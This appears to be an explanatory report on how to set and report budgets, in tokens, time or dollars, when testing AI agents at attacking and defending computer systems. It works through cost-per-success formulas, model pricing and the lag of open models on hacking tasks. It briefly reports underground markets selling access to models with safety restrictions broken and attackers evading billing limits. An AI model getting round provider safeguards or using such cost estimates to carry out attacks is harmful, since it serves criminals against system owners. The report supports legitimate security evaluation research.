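# Anchoring AI attacker and defender budgets to real-world dollar costs

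## What budgets do in contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

Researchers test AI systems both at breaking into computers and at protecting them, and people cite the results when they argue about which side AI helps more. Every such test gives each system a budget, which is a limit on the text it processes, the steps it takes, the hours it runs or the money it spends. Both the size of the budget and the unit it is set in can decide which side appears to win. Anchoring a budget to real-world costs means basing it on what actual attackers and defenders pay, rather than choosing a round number that keeps the experiment affordable.

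### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that someone could use to make the system do something its owner forbids. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the weakness. IEEE's reference article *Exploit* describes a vulnerability as theoretical until an exploit turns it into an attack. A patch is a change to the software that removes the weakness. NIST calls it a "repair job" that may not be the best repair, since developers often find a better one in time for the next release.

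*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, gives an example from Lunary, a platform for developing AI applications. One user could delete another user's project because the code never checked for permission. The missing check is the vulnerability, a script that carries out the forbidden deletion is the exploit, and the patch adds the check.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from 40 real flaws in 25 open-source systems. For each flaw, a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, had awarded between $10 and $30,485. The AI systems had to detect a flaw without knowing where it was, exploit a flaw that the testers described, or patch one. A patch passed only if it stopped the exploit and the rest of the software still worked as before.

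### Agents and tokens

A language model continues text, which it reads and writes in tokens (short words or pieces of words), and providers bill its use by the token. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) explains that a model by itself cannot run programs and has no lasting memory. An agent is a model combined with software that supplies both. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next command. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or something stops it. A run is one such attempt at one task, from start to success, failure or cut-off.

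An agent reads far more than it writes because the model keeps rereading the growing record of its run. OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Sol is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, but input cached from an earlier step costs only 20 cents per million. Two runs on the same model with the same total number of tokens can therefore cost quite different amounts.

### Flags, and contests with an opponent

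Most tests of AI attackers use capture-the-flag tasks. The organiser hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and an attacker shows that the attack worked by submitting the flag. In the most common format, called jeopardy, the tasks are separate puzzles worth points, and no defender tries to keep the attacker out.

The attack-defence format adds an opponent. Each team usually runs a copy of the same vulnerable service on its own server, tries to steal flags from the other teams' copies, and repairs its own copy to stop them doing the same (Debono, 2026, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). The score depends on the flags and on whether the service stays up.

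Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put AI agents on both sides of such a contest. They ran 23 fifteen-minute matches on Hack The Box, a security training platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to attack and one to defend. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its own team's machine, while the attacking agent had only the network address of the other team's machine. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available. The availability points discouraged defenders from protecting a machine by switching it off.

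Other studies compare attack with defence without pitting agents against each other. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested a set of models on offence with capture-the-flag puzzles, and on defence by asking them to work out from a fictional company's logs what intruders had done. The choice of budget still matters, because readers will want to compare the offensive and defensive scores. Kassianik and colleagues use dollars as the common scale to allow that comparison.

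### Why every trial has a cut-off

In practice, agents need limits because they get stuck, which costs money. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that models may keep working on a task they have no realistic prospect of finishing, and that commands may hang indefinitely.

Tests also need a budget to define failure, because without a limit, an agent that has not found the flag might still find it later. A 40% success rate is therefore always a rate within some budget, even if the testers don't report that budget.

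The cut-off therefore affects the measured result. Kassianik and colleagues abort a run that exceeds its cost cap and record it as failed, which is the normal practice. Larger budgets tend to raise success rates, so, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out, a score that is still climbing when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. In a contest, a budget too small for the attacker also makes the defender look strong, even if the defender did nothing useful. Balassone and colleagues suspect that something like this affected their own matches, where fifteen minutes may have been too short for multi-stage attacks.

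Human players face the same problem now that they use AI systems in competitions. Debono, whose security firm OtterSec sponsors such events, complains that a jeopardy leaderboard increasingly measures "token budget rather than skill".

### The units

Testers set budgets in tokens, turns, hours or dollars, and fixing one of these leaves the others loose.

A token budget is easy to enforce because the software counts tokens anyway, but someone still has to decide which tokens to include. AISI's software can count all tokens, only those the model writes, or a weighted total in which, for instance, an input token counts as a tenth of an output token.

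A turn is one call to the model, however much the model reads or writes in it. Turn limits are simple, but they are a poor measure of effort. Models under the same cap on steps or rounds can use very different numbers of tokens. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) gives an example from outside security, in which models developed game-playing programs under the same limit on interactions with the games. GPT6-sol used 260 million tokens, while Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million.

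A budget in hours can count time on the clock or only working time, which leaves out periods when the agent is waiting for a busy provider to respond. Teams with equal time can still run up different bills. In one of the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, on a machine named Intertwined, both teams had fifteen minutes and the same model, but one team's model use cost $11.87 and the other's cost $1.83.

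To enforce a dollar budget, the software multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their price and stops the run when the total reaches the cap. Capture-the-flag tests usually allow about $3 per attempt. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports limits near that figure, adjusted slightly for more expensive and cheaper models, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) applies a flat $3. Both papers justify the figure by citing earlier evaluations that used it. This is a sensible way to keep results comparable across papers, but it ties the budget to a research convention rather than to what real attackers and defenders spend.

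A dollar budget can be split by type of spending. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, each team had one allowance for language models and another for computing, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the firm that came second.

### Equal tokens, unequal money

Testers must also decide how the attacker's budget relates to the defender's. Token parity gives both sides the same number of model tokens, whatever those tokens cost. Time parity gives them the same amount of wall-clock time, and dollar parity gives them the same amount of money. Realistic spending gives each side what its real counterpart would spend, even if one side gets many times more than the other.

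A hypothetical case shows how much the budget can affect a contest. An attacking agent runs on a model that costs $1 per million tokens, and a defending agent runs on a stronger model that costs $10 per million. (For simplicity, input and output tokens have the same price.) The attacker needs 6 million tokens to find and exploit a certain flaw, and the defender needs 1 million to find and patch it.

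| Rule for the budgets | Attacker may use | Defender may use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens each | 2 million tokens, $2 | 2 million tokens, $20 | Only the defender finishes |
| $8 each | 8 million tokens | 0.8 million tokens | Only the attacker finishes |
| $20 each | 20 million tokens | 2 million tokens | Both could finish, so speed decides |
| Realistic spending, if the real sums were $4 and $15 | 4 million tokens | 1.5 million tokens | Only the defender finishes |

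The agents and the flaw are the same in every row. The first rule treats the two sides equally in one sense, but it also gives the defender ten times as much money. The two rows with equal dollars also differ from each other, so testers who choose equal dollar budgets must still specify the amount. Time matters again when each side has $20, because a patch is of little use after the break-in.

A tenfold price gap is plausible. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 10 cents for GPT-6 Luna, a hundredfold difference. If both sides use the same model, the gap mostly closes, but not entirely, because one side may read more and the other write more.

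### Net advantage

Most of these trials bear on the larger question of whether AI is making attack easier more quickly than it is making defence easier. "Net advantage" means that AI helps one side more than the other.

Much of the argument in this area considers only one side, or considers one side first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) treats the balance between attackers and defenders as economic. It argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, so small or unusual systems that attackers used to ignore because each took too much manual work become worth attacking. If that is right, attackers gain, but whether they gain a net advantage also depends on what defenders gain from their own agents. The same paper urges defenders to build offensive agents and use them to find out which weaknesses attackers are likely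 to exploit.

A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders measures how the two sides compare under its rules. Judging whether AI has given either side a net advantage also requires knowing how they compared before AI, or how they would compare without it. If AI attackers win six matches out of ten, human attackers might have beaten human defenders just as often on the same machines, in which case AI has not changed the balance between them.

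Both kinds of statement depend on the budget. Someone who ran only the first row of the table could report that the defence holds, and someone who ran only the second could report that it fails, without either making an error in the experiment. Choosing between the rows requires facts that contests don't produce, namely what real attackers spend to get into a system and what real defenders spend to keep them out, including the costs of people and repairs as well as model use. The evidence on this may be poor. Even someone who knew both sums to the dollar would still have to decide whether a trial should equalise them or reproduce the difference.

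## How an agent's run becomes a cost per success

If an agent's run costs $4, a successful attack costs more than that on average, because many runs fail and many targets contain nothing to exploit. To calculate the cost per success, testers need the cost of a run, the success rate and, unless someone has pointed the agent at a known flaw, the share of targets that have an exploitable flaw.

### The bill for a run

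Since new input, cached input and output have different prices, the bill is a sum:

> run cost = (new input tokens × price) + (cached input tokens × price) + (output tokens × price) + paid tools + computing

Reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out what to do next, normally count as output. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) counts them this way and prices its runs at providers' published rates.

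*SecProbe* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 20 cents per million new input tokens, 2 cents per million cached ones and $1.20 per million output tokens. Suppose an agent reads 1 million new tokens and 9 million cached ones, and writes 100,000. The run costs 20 + 18 + 12 cents, or 50 cents. If the provider had cached nothing, the same run would have cost $2.12. (List prices are only one possible basis, and not everyone pays them.)

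Some agents also call a second model to summarise the run so far or suggest where to look, and its tokens belong in the total. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) studied 200 runs in which agents searched open-source programs for flaws that cause a crash. Helper models used 7% of the tokens. Four add-on methods for making agents more efficient all raised the total cost of one agent, OpenCode, which was already solving every task.

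Paid tools can cost more than the tokens. In their defensive tests, Kassianik and colleagues added half a cent for each web search and $1.29 for each purchase of a domain name's ownership history. One purchase would more than triple the cost of the 50-cent run above. They counted the $1.29 even when a saved copy answered the query, so that the total reflected what the agent would normally have to buy. They left out the cost of the computing cluster, the log-search system, storage and the time an analyst would need to review the answers.

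### Dividing by the success rate

If testers make N runs at an average cost of c, and a share s of the runs succeed, they spend Nc and get Ns successes, so each success costs c/s. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of new AI models, calls this the expected cost per success in *When Success Rates Mislead* and proposes that testers report it next to the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ratio from probability. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the first success takes 1/s attempts on average, which cost c/s in total.

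In Irregular's simplest example, an agent solves a task in 1% of runs, and each run costs $1. Even at that low rate, an attacker would spend about $100 per success on average. The amount varies widely, so an attacker with a budget of exactly $100 would fail 37% of the time, and would need about $300 for a 95% chance of success.

The c in the formula has to include failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones because a failing agent continues until it reaches its limit. On one of Irregular's challenges, which involved several steps through a network, successful runs cost an average of $7.15, while the average across all runs was $40.18. With a success rate of 4.16%, the cost per success was $965. On another challenge, about the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, the average run cost $3.81 and 1.7% of runs succeeded, so the cost per success was $224.

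The cost per success includes the cost of failed runs, so it differs from the cost of a successful run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's successful runs were much cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token for both. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded far more often (63% against 14% on the easy challenges in one set), so its cost per success was probably lower too, unless its failed runs were much more expensive.

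Cheap tokens don't guarantee cheap successes. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), the model with the lowest token price, GPT-5-nano, needed the most calls and the most time per task. Cost also depends on the software around the model. Lu and Chen ran three agents on the same ten tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenCode solved all ten for $8.58, or 86 cents each. The agent from the Cybench benchmark solved five for $49.34, or $9.87 each. These figures are rough because each agent ran each task only once, but luck alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap. A cost per success therefore applies to the model and its software together, not to the model alone.

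The cost per success also depends on what counts as success. Lu and Chen's Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, crashed eight of the ten programs for $21.43, or $2.68 per crash. Only five of those crashes disappeared in the repaired version of the program, which is the evidence that the agent had found the benchmark's intended flaw. Counting only those five, each success cost $4.29.

Defenders often also have to pay for checking an agent's output, such as a proposed patch or an account of what an intruder did. Attackers usually know when an attempt has worked, because they have the data or the access. If checking costs v per run, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/s. Claude Opus 4.8 answered Kassianik and colleagues' defensive questions for less than a dollar each. Ten minutes of review at $50 an hour would add more than $8 to each answer.

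### Two estimates from 2024

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) calculated the cost of a successful exploit by GPT-4. They gave an agent 15 real flaws that were already public, along with the official description of each, and let it try each flaw five times. The agent read 347,000 tokens and wrote 1,700 in an average run. At GPT-4's prices then, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, that came to $3.52, nearly all of it for reading. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs, so each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. They assumed a human expert would take 30 minutes at $50 an hour, which is $25, or 2.8 times as much.

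The $8.80 figure counts repeated exploits of the same flaw as separate successes. The agent's 75 runs cost $264 at $3.52 each and exploited 13 different flaws, or about $20 per flaw. The human estimate of $25 was also per flaw, so the gap is narrower than the factor of 2.8 suggests, although a real attacker would stop after the first success and pay less than $20.

A companion paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 test websites without telling it what vulnerabilities they had. Runs cost $4.189 on average and 42.7% succeeded. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives $9.81 per hacked website. The estimated cost for a human was about $80, roughly eight times as much.

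Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the assumed human time. For the websites, the researchers tried several of the hacks themselves, estimated that one check takes about 20 minutes, and allowed five checks per site, for a total of 100 minutes. The other paper assumed 30 minutes for a known flaw. If the two assumptions were swapped, the human would cost 2.5 times as much as the agent for a website and 9.5 times as much for a known flaw. At $50 an hour, a person who needs 11 or 12 minutes costs about the same as either agent. Neither paper timed a group of experts on the same tasks, and both describe their figures as rough. The figures are good evidence that an agent's exploit could already cost around $10 in early 2024, but they only weakly support an estimate of how much cheaper that was than a person.

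### When nobody knows whether there is a flaw

Every target in those two tests contained a flaw, and real targets often don't. If a share r of targets contain an exploitable flaw (the incidence rate), and the agent succeeds on a share s of those, then N runs on N targets produce Nrs successes. The cost per success becomes

> c / (rs)

If a run costs $4 and succeeds on 40% of flawed targets, an exploit costs $10 when every target is flawed and $1,000 when one in a hundred is. The formula uses a single cost per run, c, for flawed and sound targets. A run on a sound target may well cost more, since the agent keeps searching until its budget runs out. In that case, c should be the average cost over both kinds of target, weighted by r, the share that are flawed.

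In their website paper, Fang and colleagues also ran their agent on about 50 real websites and report that it found a flaw in one. If each run cost $4.189, the same as the laboratory runs, that is about $210 for one flaw, over twenty times the laboratory figure. One success in 50 is thin evidence, though, and a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%, which puts the cost per success between about $40 and $8,000.

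The result also can't separate r from s, because only one site may have had a flaw, or several may have had flaws and the agent missed the others. The researchers had also chosen older sites and excluded those that looked safe. An attacker would do the same, because screening raises r, but the total cost should then include the cost of screening.

Having to locate the flaw lowers s even when r is 1. When Fang and colleagues withheld the official descriptions in their study of known flaws, the agent had five tries at each of the 15 flaws and exploited only one of them. It took about as many actions per run as before, so the 75 runs probably cost about $264 again. Between one and five of them succeeded, which puts the cost per successful exploit between about $53 and $264, compared with $8.80 when the agent had the description.

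### Attackers who can keep trying

Dividing by s assumes that an attacker whose run fails loses only the money spent on it. Irregular argues that this fits a large class of attackers fairly well. These attackers have limited money, target many systems and don't mind which ones they get into. They can try again because a failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged. They run little risk of punishment, and defenders have trouble telling their attempts from harmless traffic. The main barrier left is cost, and Irregular says these attackers could afford $100 or even $1,000 per success.

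A skilled group, often working for a state, that wants to get into one particular system cares more about its chance of succeeding within a few tries than about the average cost per success. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a political incident.

The dollar figure can also be wrong when the testers assumed the right kind of attacker. An attacker with better tools would pay less than the testers did, and one who couldn't reproduce their agent would pay more. Irregular recommends leaving a margin for these differences, and reporting token counts along with dollars because prices change.

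### How the cap changes the cost

Both c and s depend on where the testers stop a run. AISI and Irregular examined this together, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the results. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with much larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular 1,000 turns.

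In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. The pattern later continued with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found that the model's performance was still rising at 50 million tokens on single tasks and at 100 million on simulated networks.

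AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few near $100. Even at these prices, testing gets expensive, because reliable estimates need many tasks and several runs of each.

A higher cap raises both the success rate and the average cost per run, so the cost per success can rise or fall. In the invented example below, an agent makes 100 runs. None succeeds for $1 or less, 5 succeed at $2, and each further doubling of the cap adds 10 successes. For simplicity, each success comes just as the run's spending reaches one of the caps.

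| Cap per run | Cost of 100 runs | Successes | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 0 | No estimate | No successes |
| $2 | $200 | 5 | $40 | $20 |
| $4 | $390 | 15 | $26 | $19 |
| $8 | $730 | 25 | $29 | $34 |
| $16 | $1,330 | 35 | $38 | $60 |

With a very low cap, the money goes to runs that stop before they can succeed. Raising the cap lets some of them succeed, and the average cost per success falls as long as each extra success costs less than the current average. Beyond $4 in this example, extra successes cost more than that, so the average rises. In general, if F(b) is the share of runs that would succeed after spending at most b, the average run under a cap of B costs the integral of 1 − F(b) from 0 to B, and the cost per success is that integral divided by F(B).

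According to AISI, cost per success rises because many of the agents still working late in a run have already made a fatal mistake or gone down a dead end, and more tokens only prolong the failure. On the hard tasks that AISI and Irregular plotted, the measured cost per success did fall and then rise.

Kassianik and colleagues' results for DeepSeek v4 Flash lie on the rising part. Under a cap of $0.80 the model solved 76.1% of their capture-the-flag puzzles at $1.03 per solve, and under a cap of $2.10 it solved 86.4% at $1.45. Each extra solve cost about $4.60. They obtained the lower-cap result by replaying the same runs and counting as failures those that had spent more than $0.80, which is reasonable because the agents didn't know their budgets. The absolute figures may be about three times too high, however. Each model attempted the 39 puzzles three times, and the total bill seems to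 cover all 117 runs while the number of solves covers only 39. (For Claude Opus 4.8, dividing the bill by 39 gives $2.43 a run, more than the cap allowed.)

An attacker with plenty of interchangeable targets would choose the cap with the lowest cost per success. A tester who uses any other cap will overstate what that attacker has to pay. But the cap with the lowest cost per success is a poor choice for testing whether a model can do something at all. In the invented example, the agent succeeds 15% of the time at that cap but reaches 35% with more money. Irregular suggests setting the cap by what the relevant attackers could afford.

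### Where the formula fails

Averaging cost per success over several tasks can mislead badly. Suppose two tasks each cost $4 a run, and an agent solves one 80% of the time and the other never. Together they have a success rate of 40% and a cost per success of $10. Taken separately, the first task costs $5 per success. No run in the test solved the second, so Erol and colleagues would call its cost infinite. The $10 figure is correct only for someone who divides runs equally between the two tasks and doesn't care which one succeeds. It is too high for an attacker who can recognise the easy task and too low for one who needs the hard one.

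The $9.81 per website is an average of this sort. Fang and colleagues' agent succeeded every time on two of the 15 sites, one time in five on three others, and never on four. If all runs cost about the same, a success cost roughly $4 on the first two sites and $21 on the next three, and there is no estimate for the four where the agent never succeeded.

Leaving out the unsolved tasks avoids the infinities, but a model that solves one more very hard challenge, at great expense, can then look less economical than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives Irregular's results for GPT-5.2 in three categories, with average costs per success of $3.70, $10.80 and $12.90, counting only the challenges that the model solved. This way of counting may partly explain why, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model was slightly stronger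 than GPT-5.5 but cost as much per success or slightly more. Solving more tasks doesn't always raise the cost per success, however. GPT-5.5 solved seven of 11 long scenarios where GPT-5.4 had solved five, and its cost per success was still 2.7 times lower.

Even when every run fails, the results help estimate the cost per success if the testers report what they spent. If n independent runs all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence, when n is more than a few dozen). The cost per success is then probably more than a third of the total spent, so spending $10,000 without a success suggests a cost per success above about $3,300. Irregular makes the same point by contrasting a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the testers abandoned after $2.

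Retries are also less independent than the formula requires. If every attempt on every website had the same 42.7% chance of success, five attempts per site would have broken into 94% of the sites. Fang and colleagues' agent broke into 73%. The gap is partly due to sites differing in difficulty, so a failure suggests that the target is hard. In the two-task example, an attacker who picks a task at random has a 40% chance of success on the first try, 13% on the second if the first fails, and 3% on the third if both fail. An attacker who keeps retrying because they expect success to cost $10 on average could spend without limit.

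When targets notice failed attempts, the cost per success can be right for an attacker who will accept any target but almost meaningless for one who wants a specific system. Irregular's cryptography challenge cost $3.81 a run, with a 1.7% success rate. If each failed attempt also had a 10% chance of closing the route for good, an attacker who wanted one particular system would have only a 15% chance of ever getting in, and would spend $33 on average before succeeding or being shut out. An attacker with an endless supply of similar systems could move on to the next one, and would still pay about $224 per success ($33/0.15, before rounding).

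Even the indiscriminate attacker pays more if being noticed costs something, such as the loss of accounts or rented servers. With a chance d that a failure is noticed and a loss of L each time, the cost per success is

> c/s + dL(1 − s)/s

At d = 10% and L = $1,000, the cost per success rises from $224 to about $6,000, nearly all of which comes from being caught. When s is small, the agent fails many times for each success, so even a modest penalty per failure can add far more to the cost than tokens do. Tests without an active defender leave out the cost of being caught.

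## Which price to charge for model use

Converting the tokens in an agent's log to dollars requires choosing a price, and that choice can change the total by a factor of 100.

### One run at several prices

At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Sol, the earlier run of 1 million new tokens, 9 million cached tokens and 100,000 written tokens costs $4.80. The table compares this with other ways of paying. The subscription and self-hosting rows use invented assumptions about usage and hardware, and use the same token count for every model.

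| Price applied | Cost of the run | Who pays | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, nothing cached | $21.00 | The customer | Public |
| List price with the cached rate | $4.80 | The customer | Public, but the log must count cached tokens separately |
| $20 monthly subscription, 100 such runs a month | $0.20 | The subscriber, and the provider if the fee doesn't cover its costs | The fee is public, but the price per token depends on use |
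| Self-hosted open model, one agent | $20.00 | Whoever rents the hardware | Rental prices are public, but speed varies with the set-up |
| Self-hosted open model, 40 agents at once | $0.50 | Whoever rents the hardware | As above |
| Illicit access | Unknown | The attacker pays part, and the account's owner or the provider pays the rest | Poorly |

Large customers may also negotiate private discounts, which outsiders can rarely check. A big company defending its network is more likely to get one than a small criminal group.

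The price of a flat subscription doesn't depend on how many tokens the subscriber uses. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, advertising access to GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. Until subscribers reach the plan's limits, another run costs them nothing, so they would be constrained by the number of runs the plan allows rather than by a dollar cap on each run.

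Self-hosting means running an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters (its weights) anyone can download, on hardware that the user owns or rents. The cost per token is the rental divided by the throughput:

> cost per million tokens = hourly rental ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour

In the table, the hardware costs $40 an hour and a run takes half an hour. A single agent uses about 20 million tokens an hour, which works out to $2 per million. If the same hardware can serve 40 agents at once without slowing down, the price falls to 5 cents per million. Self-hosting therefore suits an attacker with thousands of targets much better than one with a single target, who pays for a mostly idle machine.

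The strongest open models also need a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is about 1.56 terabytes in size and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A budget that assumed Kimi K3's abilities at the cost of a single chip would therefore be too low.

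Some attackers also modify the models they download. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models for intelligence work. A price per token leaves out the fixed cost of retraining.

Many users of open models pay a hosting company by the token instead of hosting the models themselves, so the list price depends on the host. AISI priced its tests of open models at the developers' own rates but ran the models through other providers, and it warns that the real costs may differ.

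### Access that someone else pays for

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI, and said that the technology was cutting attackers' costs. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency mainly credited the wide availability of automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (The resellers sell access to commercial models without the provider's permission.)

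Other investigators have found the same trade. In September 2026 the security firm Mandiant and its parent company, Google, reported that some attackers were building systems to evade commercial AI services' billing limits, and that one group had stolen credentials for such services. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises their findings. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell access to leading models with their safety restrictions broken.

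This is good evidence that attackers use illicit access, but it doesn't show how many do or what they pay. In July, an expert told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which took more skill and computing power. Stronger open models came out between then and November, so the balance may have shifted, but the NCSC's statement doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access.

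Illicit use still has a cost, but other people bear most of it. The owner of a stolen account may get the bill, or the provider may never be paid. An attacker who buys access from a reseller pays the reseller's price. One who steals it directly pays nothing per token but gives up the chance to sell it, and an economist would count the resale value as a cost to the attacker.

A thief with a stolen account could spend far more on model use than the few dollars that most tests allow. Mandiant describes a company whose accounting agent got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000 in charges in less than an hour, with no attacker involved. The thief would be limited by how long the access lasted before someone noticed and cut it off, which is closer to a budget in hours than in dollars.

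### Whether a cheap model can replace an expensive one

A low price per token is only useful to an attacker if the model can do the job. One way to judge this is by how long ago the best closed models, which only their developers can run or license, were as good as today's best open models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for general ability. It takes each open model's score on an index that combines many tests, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears.

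Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking than they do overall. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind in hacking, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the overall gap had averaged four months since January. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

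AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, depending on the task. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks that each tested a specific skill. On a 32-step attack through a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models. *how far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and finds a gap almost twice as large on the private ones. Some of that difference may arise because private testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and those hosts may run the open models badly. The gap may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter controls on chips and on copying the abilities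 of American models could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind.

Open models can do a great deal even when they are six or seven months behind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier, and conclude that both are strong at building complete exploits without help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but their view fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's measurement.

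Where an open model is good enough, the savings can be large. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents. These comparisons favour the cheaper models, though, because they leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. On the simulated network, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek didn't get nearly as far, so an attacker who needed to get through that network couldn't simply switch to it.

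The right price therefore depends on the difficulty of the attack. The NCSC says the recent attacks exploited no new weaknesses, so a cheap open model may be enough for much of today's crime. The open model's price is irrelevant for an attack that only the latest closed models can carry out.

### Why old dollar figures go out of date

The price per token, the number of tokens per run and the success rate all change over time, and people often conflate these changes by saying "AI is getting cheaper".

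The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Mozilla estimates that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about 40 cents now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Users have to switch to newer models as they appear to get this fiftyfold saving, since it isn't a cut in the price of GPT-4 itself.

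Newer models can also cost more per token. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which is 39 times its estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released that April. Someone who always uses the most capable model may see no fall in price.

Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same job, as researchers have found with exploits of smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain). Suppose an old model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 10 million per run and succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs $50. Its successor costs $4 per million, uses 3 million per run and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs $20. The cost per success falls by 60% even though the price per token doubles. Applying the new price to the old model's logged runs would give $100 per success, five times what the new model actually costs.

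To restate the cost of an old result, researchers should keep the token log, apply prices labeled with a date and model name, and report both the original and new totals. For example, this method can be applied to Fang and colleagues' test of known flaws, which used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens per run.

| | GPT-4 prices, early 2024 | GPT-6 Sol prices, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
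| Output, per million tokens | $30 | $10 |
| Cost of input | $3.47 | $0.69 |
| Cost of output | $0.05 | $0.02 |
| Cost per run | $3.52 | $0.71 |
| Cost per success at 40% | $8.80 | $1.78 |

The second total isolates the effect of price, which here is a fivefold fall. It keeps the old model's token count and success rate, so it doesn't estimate what the exploits would cost with GPT-6 Sol. A newer model would probably need a different number of tokens and succeed more often. Even the same text can come to a different number of tokens in another model, and only a new test can measure all these changes.

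The log also needs to record new input, cached input and output separately, along with the model and the date. The published averages don't separate new input from repeated input, because nobody needed the distinction to calculate the bill in 2024. If 90% of the input had qualified for GPT-6 Sol's cached rate, the run would cost 15 cents instead of 71, and each success would cost 37 cents.

### List prices or attackers' prices

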